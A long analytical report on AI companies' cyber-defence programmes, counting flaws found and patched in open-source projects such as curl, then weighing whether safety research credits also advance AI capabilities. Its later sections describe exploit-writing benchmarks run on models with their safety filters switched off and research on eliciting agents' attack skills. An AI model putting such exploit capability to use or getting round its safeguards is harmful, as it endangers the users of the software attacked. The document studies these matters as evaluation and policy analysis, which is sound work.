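Software repairs are easier to count than research results. After somebody finds a security flaw, a developer has to confirm it, judge how serious it is and write a patch (a code change that removes the flaw). Attackers who know about the flaw can still exploit it until users install the patch. The number of patches that reach users is therefore a better measure of whether free models help defenders than the number of known flaws.

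The most detailed results come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted this model because attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws. It promised up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to the model and $125 per million it writes. The partners therefore received permission to use a restricted model as well as a discount. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

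### From suspected flaws to patches

The published figures mostly concern open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. Its maintainers, the people who look after it, are often volunteers. Anthropic ran the scans behind these figures itself and sent the maintainers its findings, so the figures show what happens when a company reports flaws to a project, not what happens when the project gets free access to a model.

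In a progress update of 22 May, again titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. The model rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical. Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real, and 62.4 per cent to be both real and of high or critical severity.

Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. That is 14 per cent of the flaws disclosed and about 1 per cent of those the model had flagged. The 530 include some that Anthropic had passed on without outside review, at the maintainers' request, so they are not a subset of the 1,752. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

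Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Some projects release patches without announcing them, so Anthropic may have missed a few. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Later figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity, help show how much each reason mattered. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May counts of reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

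| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, so the May figure was low partly because maintainers had had little time to write patches. But by November they had had the 1,596 flaws reported in May for more than five months, and the 629 patches would cover only 39 per cent of those flaws even if none were for later reports. Between the two dates, the total number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the total number of patches by about 23 a week.

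Duplicate reports make the comparison less exact. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic found that many of its reports described the same flaws, and it stopped counting the duplicates and some reports it had withdrawn. If the May total included many of these, maintainers had fewer flaws to fix than that total.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also doubts the patch count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

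Anthropic's accuracy figure, which had risen to 94.2 per cent by November, is a poor measure of the work that maintainers face. It includes real flaws that somebody else had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It also covers only findings that outside firms checked, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though it notes that users may not have installed them.

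The severity of the flaws is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), covers flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

### More reports than a project can handle

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In *curl up 2026 summary* and other posts from that month, Stenberg (2026) describes accepting an offer of free access to Mythos Preview, signing a contract, and then waiting weeks without receiving access. Eventually somebody else ran the scan for him. The report listed five "confirmed" flaws, of which the curl team accepted one, at low severity. The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs.

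Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had the advantage of going first, when there were more bugs and they were easier to find. Still, the fixes show how much a project could do without the restricted model.

By then curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg spent most of his working time checking them, writing patches and explaining the flaws to users. He asked companies that depend on curl for money so that the project could pay more developers. He then announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl would accept no security reports in July.

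In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl enrolled and received reports of 45 supposed security flaws in a single email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting for a fix when he wrote. He thought other people would probably have found these flaws if curl hadn't asked Anthropic to look, and said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

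Yet a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg's team rated its severity high. As of May, no curl flaw had received that rating since October 2023. The flaw probably also prompted an early release, since Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team moved the next version forward by a few weeks after a report of one significant flaw. A simple count of patches would give the fix for this flaw the same weight as a trivial one.

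Whether a free scan leads to more repairs depends on how busy the maintainers already are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can fix five flaws a week. If it receives three reports a week, a scan that adds four more raises its repairs from three to five. If it already receives eight, the scan adds no repairs and the queue grows faster. A scan can still help a team this busy if it finds something worse than the flaws in the queue, as happened with curl, or if it supplies a patch that saves the team work. Some of the patches OSS Scanner suggested were almost exactly right, but Stenberg says that more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

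### Who could have fixed the flaws anyway

The large companies in Glasswing have engineers to repair their own products. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many patches as usual in a release. These companies could have paid for the model, so most of the credits probably funded work they would have done anyway. The benefit of being allowed to use the model depends on what they would have found with other models.

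Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the strongest evidence that the restricted model, Mythos Preview, made a difference. While testing it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that anyone could pay to use.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The two versions of Firefox contain different code, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Mozilla spent the same amount of staff time and computing on each search. Mozilla may also have become better at using AI to find flaws. If Opus 4.6 would have found 100 of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with the same effort (an invented figure), then the permission added 171. But the first search may have removed the easiest flaws, which would make the second result more impressive. Mozilla could get a clearer answer by running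 both models on one version of Firefox with the same budget.

Anthropic also reports that customers of Claude Security, a tool for companies to scan their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7. That is about 700 a week, around 30 times the later rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. The work needed neither free credits nor a restricted model, since the customers paid for the tool and Opus 4.7 was generally available.

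But Anthropic doesn't say how many customers there were, how severe the flaws were or how many the companies would have fixed without AI. A company can also change its own code without waiting for a volunteer to agree, and Anthropic says this explains much of the difference in speed. The figure is good evidence that companies with paid staff can fix a lot with a public model, but it doesn't show that they would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview.

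Outsiders disagree about how much better the restricted model was than others. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that it finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail to check its results. Anthropic cites the security platform XBOW, which called the model a significant step up in a test of attacks on websites. Tests of attacking skill are an indirect guide to how many more flaws a defender will find and fix.

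Later work on curl supports Schneier. AISLE (2026), a company that makes AI security tools, says that Stenberg's post about the Mythos scan prompted a lot of research by others. A later curl release fixed a record 18 security flaws, six of which AISLE claims to have found. Some of the 18 may have been added after Mythos Preview scanned the code, but others were probably already there. Before Glasswing began, Anthropic had itself found over 500 flaws in open-source software with Opus 4.6, according to its announcement of an earlier version of its scanning tool.

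Price matters more to volunteer maintainers. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, argues that these maintainers will adopt the tools widely only if access is free. In an invented example, a scan using 100 million input tokens and five million output tokens on Mythos Preview would cost $3,125 at the list price. Few volunteers would pay that to improve software they give away. Free access could therefore allow a scan that wouldn't otherwise happen, but someone would still need to spend time on the repairs.

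The Apache Software Foundation, an open-source organisation, did much of this work in advance. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how staff used donated access to scan 230 collections of code in three days in August. Beforehand, the committees behind 75 projects had described which parts of their software mattered most and which risks they had already accepted. Scans that used these descriptions produced fewer findings that maintainers would have dismissed, and cost about a fifth less because the model spent less time rediscovering old decisions.

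Apache attached a draft patch to each critical flaw and sent the findings to the affected projects. It said the repairs were still under way but gave no number. Apache already had a scanning system that could use public models, and had run both that system and Glasswing's method on the same code to compare them. Publishing the confirmed flaws that each method found would show what Glasswing's method added, especially if Apache recorded which models it had used.

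### How many months early access bought

If a defender could have run the same scan later, early access only saves her the time between the day she received it and the day she could otherwise have used a comparable model for security work. A general release doesn't necessarily end that period. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Claude Fable 5 made a model of this class broadly available but blocked "dual-use" cyber work, tasks that help attackers as well as defenders.

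On 21 August, 136 days after Glasswing's launch, Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They could see the findings and suggested patches but couldn't use the model directly. Glasswing's original partners could therefore start scanning their own code about four and a half months before Enterprise customers, and those that started before the announcement had several more weeks. Organisations that joined in early June had a lead of less than three months.

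The head start was longer for direct use. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a programme for qualifying security professionals, with three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. By then, an original partner had already had access for six months. Apache's August scans probably brought the work forward by a few weeks at most, because the Enterprise offer arrived in the same month. The donation may have helped more by providing money than by coming early.

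Some partners may have gained even less. Five of the eleven launch partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also among the companies that OpenAI said had joined its own cyber access scheme nine days later. If OpenAI's restricted models were nearly as good, those five would soon have had similar help anyway. Neither AI company has published a comparison of what the two models found in the same company's code.

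The value of the time gained also depends on when attackers get similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Suppose early access lets a company patch a flaw in May instead of September. The earlier patch spares customers two months of exposure if attackers can first find the flaw in July, but either patch is in time if attackers can't find it until December. A volunteer project that takes nine months to patch the same flaw could be too late even with early access.

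### OpenAI's billion dollars

The first recipients of OpenAI's $10 million in cyber credits were established security companies. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many flaws those companies have fixed with the credits. Its $1 billion Daybreak pledge in September extends to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers.

These organisations are less likely than a security company to buy a cyber model, so more of their use should depend on free access. But a small water company may have nobody who can judge whether a reported flaw is real. If the flaw is in a supplier's software, the company may also have to wait for the supplier to patch it. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only to defenders with enough training and support.

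OpenAI did not say how much of the $1 billion will pay for people to help. Its announcement describes the sum in one place as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as $1 billion of subsidised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products. Without a breakdown, the figure can't be compared directly with a budget for hiring engineers.

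OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits within six months, by early March 2027. Together they would have to use about $5.5 million worth a day at face value. If the total were split evenly among a hypothetical 10,000 organisations, each would get $100,000, which is a lot of model use for a small town's computer department. The deadline could get help to defenders before attackers catch up, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to favour organisations that can use many credits quickly, and these tend to have more staff.

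The results reported so far are mostly descriptive. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. It says teams developed patches and confirmed fixes while the water systems kept running, but it doesn't say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval to use Daybreak when OpenAI made the pledge, so that number isn't evidence of uptake.

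OpenAI also held a meeting of utilities that together serve more than half the American population. As Help Net Security pointed out, that figure describes who attended. OpenAI's trial with MS-ISAC, an organisation that helps state and local governments share information about attacks, could provide more useful evidence. The trial combines access with guided training and practical help, though OpenAI hasn't said how many defenders are in the first group.

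### Paying for people's time

In March 2026, three weeks before Glasswing, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. Two of its security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money and use it to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. The sum is about 1 per cent of the face value of OpenAI's pledge.

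Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux operating system, said in the announcement that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He added that the Open Source Security Foundation had the resources to help overworked maintainers sort and process reports. His warning that somebody has to turn money into useful help before software gets fixed applies at least as much to credits.

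Kroah-Hartman said in IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* that the core Linux team could handle its workload. He was more concerned about the 500 most used open-source projects, which usually have one to five developers each. If the $12.5 million were divided equally among them, each project would get $25,000. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, an invented figure, that would pay one developer for two months. Giving larger sums to the most overloaded projects would probably do more good.

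Credits can help get software fixed if models write the patches. Zemlin reports that Kroah-Hartman, who was sceptical at first, had come to think some AI-written patches were "pretty good". In August, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software, automate patching or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. This shifts its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. A maintainer still has to check each patch, because a change that removes a flaw can break something else.

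Some companies fund this labour for commercial reasons. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat run Lightwell, a service that repairs open-source software for business customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) says Lightwell has a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers, and that it fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries (shared building blocks for programs) between June and October. Much of the work is adapting each patch to the older versions that customers still use.

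Lightwell shows that some open-source repairs happen without free access for maintainers. Its 400 fixes are hard to compare with Anthropic's 629 because the companies didn't name the libraries or say how severe the flaws were, as Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out. People outside the service have to wait until the fixes appear in the public version. A volunteer project with no paying customers can't expect the same help.

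### Comparing supported and unsupported projects

Anthropic said in May that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only patched flaws, so it could leave out a long queue of unpatched ones. If maintainers patch ten of 100 flaws after two weeks and leave the other 90 open for six months, the average time to patch is still two weeks. A better measure is the share of all reported serious flaws that a project fixes within 90 days of the first report.

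Anthropic could test whether free access leads to more fixes by assigning volunteer projects at random to four groups. Comparing projects in Glasswing with others would mislead, because Anthropic selects important projects and the maintainers who enrol may be better organised. In the trial, one group would receive scans, another would receive scans and a paid engineer to check and patch the findings, and a third would receive cash equal to the value of the second group's help. The fourth would wait six months. If the second group fixed far more than the first, labour would be the main constraint. If the third did as well as the second, projects could organise that help themselves.

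The count should include every serious flaw that a project fixes, whoever found it. Otherwise, a team that dropped other repairs to work through Anthropic's reports would appear to have achieved more than it did. Because Claude and the maintainers often disagree about severity, independent reviewers should rate it without knowing which group a project was in.

Anthropic could also use its backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws to estimate how many repairs would happen without its reports. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that had a patch before Anthropic told the maintainers about them. If other people fix 30 per cent of the unreported flaws within six months, some of the repairs that follow Anthropic's reports would probably have happened anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic tries to report the most serious flaws first. The Atlantic Council, an American think-tank,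 has called for public data on AI companies' scans of open-source code. If that data included the dates of each report and patch, outsiders could do this analysis.

Even an accurate count of serious flaws fixed is only a rough guide to how many attacks were prevented. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws. At that rate, attackers would have used about eight of the 629 flaws patched after Anthropic's reports. The rate could rise as attackers get better models, and it may be low partly because defenders patched many of the flaws in time.

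OpenAI could admit eligible utilities and local governments to Daybreak in random order, a few hundred at a time. After three months, the same inspectors would count the serious flaws still open at the organisations already admitted and at those still waiting. They could also record whether each fix was waiting for a member of staff, a supplier's patch or a chance to shut the system down.

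## Whether the subsidy also pays for capability research

The estimates so far treat every additional project as a gain. But some work funded as safety or defence also makes AI systems more capable, an effect called capability spillover. If faster progress brings dangerous systems closer, it offsets some of the credits' benefit.

Subsidizing safety work can also advance capabilities in several ways. A researcher may receive credits for a project on truthfulness and find a technique that improves models' answers to all kinds of questions. Another may build a test of a dangerous skill, which developers can use to find and correct their models' weaknesses. A developer may train later models on the text that recipients send to and receive from its current ones. And someone who learns to run experiments on a safety fellowship may later join a team that makes models more capable.

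High additionality makes the problem worse. If a researcher would have paid for the same project herself, the credits caused neither its benefits nor its side effects. A programme with 80 per cent additionality causes four times as much safety work as one with 20 per cent, but also four times as much spillover if the mix of projects is the same. Supporters who argue that credits make a large difference should therefore also expect more spillover.

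Anthropic can gain training data from its science credits even when they add no research. Under the rules it published for them in February 2026, recipients give the company a permanent licence to train models on everything they send and receive with the credits. A biologist who would otherwise have paid for the same experiment grants this licence only because she accepted the credits. Anthropic does not mention such a licence in its description of the safety programme.

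### How closely safety scores follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely results on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) follow models' general ability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Most of the team worked at CAIS, the non-profit that runs a free computing cluster.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models, and each model's result on it became its capabilities score.

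Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent that one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so a safety benchmark with that correlation is about as closely tied to general ability as another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

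The table gives some of their results, with higher scores always meaning a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives the kind of replies people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
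| Human jailbreaks | resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks examined were highly correlated with capability. Using the amount of computing that went into training each model, instead of its capabilities score, gave similar results.

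A research topic can fit a credit programme's rules and still overlap heavily with general capability. OpenAI's listed research interests, for example, include whether models cope with typos and rephrasing. AdvGLUE, a benchmark that adds typos and paraphrases to standard questions, had a 65.5 per cent correlation with general capability.

Ren and colleagues also suggest that researchers describe capability work as safety to appeal to grant-makers, but they did not measure how often this happens. Applicants to Anthropic's safety programme have a reason to do this, since the company gives the programme's credits only for safety topics.

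### What the correlations leave open

A correlation between capability and benchmark scores across finished models doesn't show that research on the benchmark makes models more capable. A student who uses credits to test ten models on TruthfulQA and publishes the scores has not improved any of them. If she works on a problem that better models will solve anyway, her project may be wasteful but harmless. Ren and colleagues therefore urge safety researchers to choose problems that will persist as models improve.

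Members of the team summarised the results in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One commenter objected that the correlations describe the history of AI rather than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Somebody could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish cause and may not hold for later models, but considered them a practical starting point. According to the post, TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models.

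A negative correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability doesn't show that the work won't also advance capabilities, either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks assess a model's potential for harm, so a newer model may rightly score worse because it could help design a weapon and an older one couldn't. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is plainly different from making it more capable, but a test that measures that knowledge could also help a developer or attacker who wants to increase it.

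Later work suggests that these correlations can change substantially as more models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Overall accuracy had a correlation of 71 per cent with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but for the ability to recognise safe records the correlation was only 16 per cent. That second figure had been 85 per cent among the first nine models tested, which would have misled a funder who relied on them about what the test measured.

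Funders could ask for more direct evidence when a project produces a new method. The researcher would apply the method to one fixed model and report the model's safety and general ability before and after. But users of Anthropic's credits can't retrain its models, so they could run this test only on methods that leave the model unchanged, such as new instructions or monitoring.

### Tests of exploit writing

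Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had supported two new benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which measure the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, called exploits. It said it was supporting other benchmarks through its researcher credits.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120.

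University and institute researchers designed the ExploitGym benchmark. Their co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments. Running GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for the full set, so a standard $1,000 credit would have covered only about 29 tasks. The companies' permission mattered even more than the money, because the main experiments ran with their safeguards switched off. When the team turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5. The researchers might have built some version of the benchmark without the companies, but they couldn't have obtained these results.

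In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divided exploitation into 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. They tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview, which they used under a collaboration agreement, achieved full code execution on 18 flaws. Of eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and using OpenAI's own coding software.

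Detailed scores show a developer where its model gets stuck. ExploitBench also gives partial credit automatically, is hard to cheat, and has public code. These features suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from its scores. Neither paper reports that anyone has trained a model on its tasks. But *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) has since used ExploitBench to measure results in a study of ways to draw out more of agents' exploit-writing ability.

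Defenders benefit too. A working exploit shows that a flaw is serious, which could help maintainers such as Stenberg's team at curl decide what to fix first. Wang, Schiller and colleagues also repeated the successful attacks with standard protections switched on, and Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45. That gives software companies an estimate of how much those protections help against current agents.

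Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have built similar tests themselves, since they employ people with the necessary skills. The public versions may therefore add little to those companies' capability research. Smaller developers and attackers could find the tests more useful, but the tests also let outsiders check how dangerous the leading models are.

### The fellowship's new tracks

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, fellows were to work only on safety. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the programme had five tracks, covering AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

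Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at tasks such as writing code, though a fellow could also use it to make a model more honest. Work on machine-learning systems can make it cheaper to train models for any purpose. Rumage doesn't say how many fellows join each track or what they study. If the tracks were equal in size, the systems and reinforcement learning tracks would have two-fifths of the fellows. We can't count the whole fellowship as safety spending without knowing how much of the fellows' work was about safety.

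A programme meant only for safety can also produce research with two uses. One paper from the first group of fellows identified $4.6 million in vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that often control money on a blockchain. The same methods could help owners protect their money or help thieves take it.

According to Rumage, 25 to 50 per cent of fellows in previous groups were offered full-time jobs at Anthropic. Whether those who accept add to spillover depends on which teams they join and what they would have done otherwise. A physicist who would have stayed in physics but now makes Claude better at coding adds to capability research. An engineer who would have made models more capable at OpenAI but joins a safety team reduces it. Anthropic could publish how many former fellows work on each kind of team and what they did before.

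### Larger credits for other work

How much credits influence what researchers choose to study depends partly on how much help is available for safety compared with other work. Anthropic also has a programme to speed up scientific discovery, especially in biology. It offers up to $20,000 in credits for six months, which is 20 times Anthropic's usual safety grant. Computer science is an eligible field, and the rules don't exclude research that makes AI more capable.

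Suppose a computer science student is choosing between a study of how models deceive people and a project to make agents better at writing code. Without credits, each would cost her $5,000 in API use. If she wins the standard $1,000 credit for the safety study, she still has to find $4,000. If the science programme accepts the coding project, it could cover the full $5,000.

The gap is even wider for the startups in Y Combinator, given the $500,000 in credits that Anthropic offers each of them.

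Safety credits may still add safety work. If Anthropic ended them and kept the science credits, the student's safety study would cost her $5,000 instead of $4,000, while the coding project would still be free. The safety credit therefore makes safety work more attractive, even though Anthropic's programmes as a whole could favour other work.

For most applicants, the effect is probably small. The science programme prefers biology and considers a team's credentials, so it might well reject the student. Biologists who apply to it are unlikely to be considering safety research, and Myers found that scientists' existing interests matter much more than the size of a prize. The relative size of the subsidies matters most for people who can easily change subject, such as new doctoral students. A small safety credit is also most likely to affect their choice. Anthropic could reduce the difference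 by making larger safety grants, which it already does in rare cases.

### What the rules exclude and who checks

Programmes can try to limit spillover by restricting who gets help and for what.

| Programme | Eligible subjects | Published checks |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | safety of machine learning, or another subject if the applicant can justify its effect on safety | new outside users must have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences |
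| Anthropic safety credits | safety and alignment topics it considers high priority | review of the application, then enforcement of the usage policy |
| OpenAI researcher credits | seven areas, including alignment, misuse and fairness, with other suggestions welcome | relevance and legitimacy before the award, progress so far if the researcher applies again |
| Anthropic science credits | most sciences, including computer science | merit and biosecurity before the award, surveys and interviews afterwards |

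CAIS has the strictest rule, which requires that another funder has already approved the researcher's safety work. Even a strict rule about subjects can't prevent all safety work from also advancing capabilities. One project on the cluster found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. This finding helps people judge whether to trust a model, but a developer who fixed the problem would also make the model more capable.

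None of the four programmes' published rules explicitly excludes safety projects that are likely to make models more capable. The rules don't mention a final report either, although BlueDot requires one for its grants. Therefore, nobody outside the programmes can tell whether recipients did the work they proposed.

The enforcement Anthropic describes may fall on the wrong people. Anthropic looks for breaches of its usage policy, so a researcher who studies jailbreaks could lose her account, even though resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation with capability. A researcher who uses "truthfulness" credits to make models answer ordinary questions better would be much less likely to break the policy. Anthropic suggests that jailbreak researchers apply to its separate bug bounty, which pays for reports of ways around its safeguards.

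A developer could estimate how common this is at little expense by choosing 100 past grants at random and asking outside researchers whether each led mainly to safety work or capability work. If they judged 20 of the 100 to have led mainly to capability work, the true share would probably be between 13 and 29 per cent, assuming their judgements were sound.

### How much capability work would cancel the gain

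The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a share c of the additional projects are really capability work, each doing harm H, while the rest are safety work, each doing good worth B. The harm cancels the gain when:

c × H = (1 − c) × B, or H / B = (1 − c) / c

| Share of additional projects that are capability work | Harm per capability project, relative to the benefit of a safety project, that cancels the gain |
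|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 20% | 4 times |
| 50% | equal |

In the first section's example, 100 grants led to 17.5 additional projects. If 20 per cent of those were capability work, there would be 14 safety projects and 3.5 capability projects. The programme would then do more harm than good if each capability project did more than four times as much harm as each safety project did good. If the number of additional projects doubled, there would be 28 safety projects and seven capability projects. The break-even ratio would still be four, but the programme's net benefit or harm would double.

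The ratio changes if one kind of project is more likely than the other to go ahead without the credits. Suppose 80 grants go to safety and 20 to capability work, but capability researchers find other money more easily because their results can be sold. If 20 per cent of the safety projects and only 5 per cent of the capability projects depend on the credits, the programme adds 16 safety projects and one capability project. The gain would then be cancelled only if a capability project did 16 times as much harm as a safety project did good. Counting grants alone would put that threshold at four.

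Supporters of credits can also argue that each project does little harm, because developers spend far more on their own research than they give to outsiders. A thousand standard grants have a face value of $1 million, while the startups in Y Combinator alone could receive up to $800 million in credits a year. A minor improvement from an outside project may make little difference to a company with large teams already working on the same problem, but the same project could matter more in safety, where fewer people work. This argument is weaker for benchmarks, because a test that costs $31,000 to run could influence a much larger training budget.

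Safety may also require some progress in general capabilities. People will need help supervising models whose work they can't check themselves, and that help may have to come from other capable models. Research on this problem, known as scalable oversight, could therefore reduce risk even if it also makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues present this argument along with the reply that such research is late-stage capability work, and that methods such as lie detectors for AI might meet some of the same need. Developers already have commercial reasons to improve general ability, so safety credits probably add more when they pay for work that developers would neglect.

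People who disagree about the harm of faster AI progress can reach opposite conclusions about the same grants. If faster progress does no harm, no amount of capability work can cancel the gain from safety work, though capability projects would still waste credits meant for safety. If a capability project does ten times as much harm as a safety project does good, the programme does more harm than good once capability work exceeds about 9 per cent of the additional projects.
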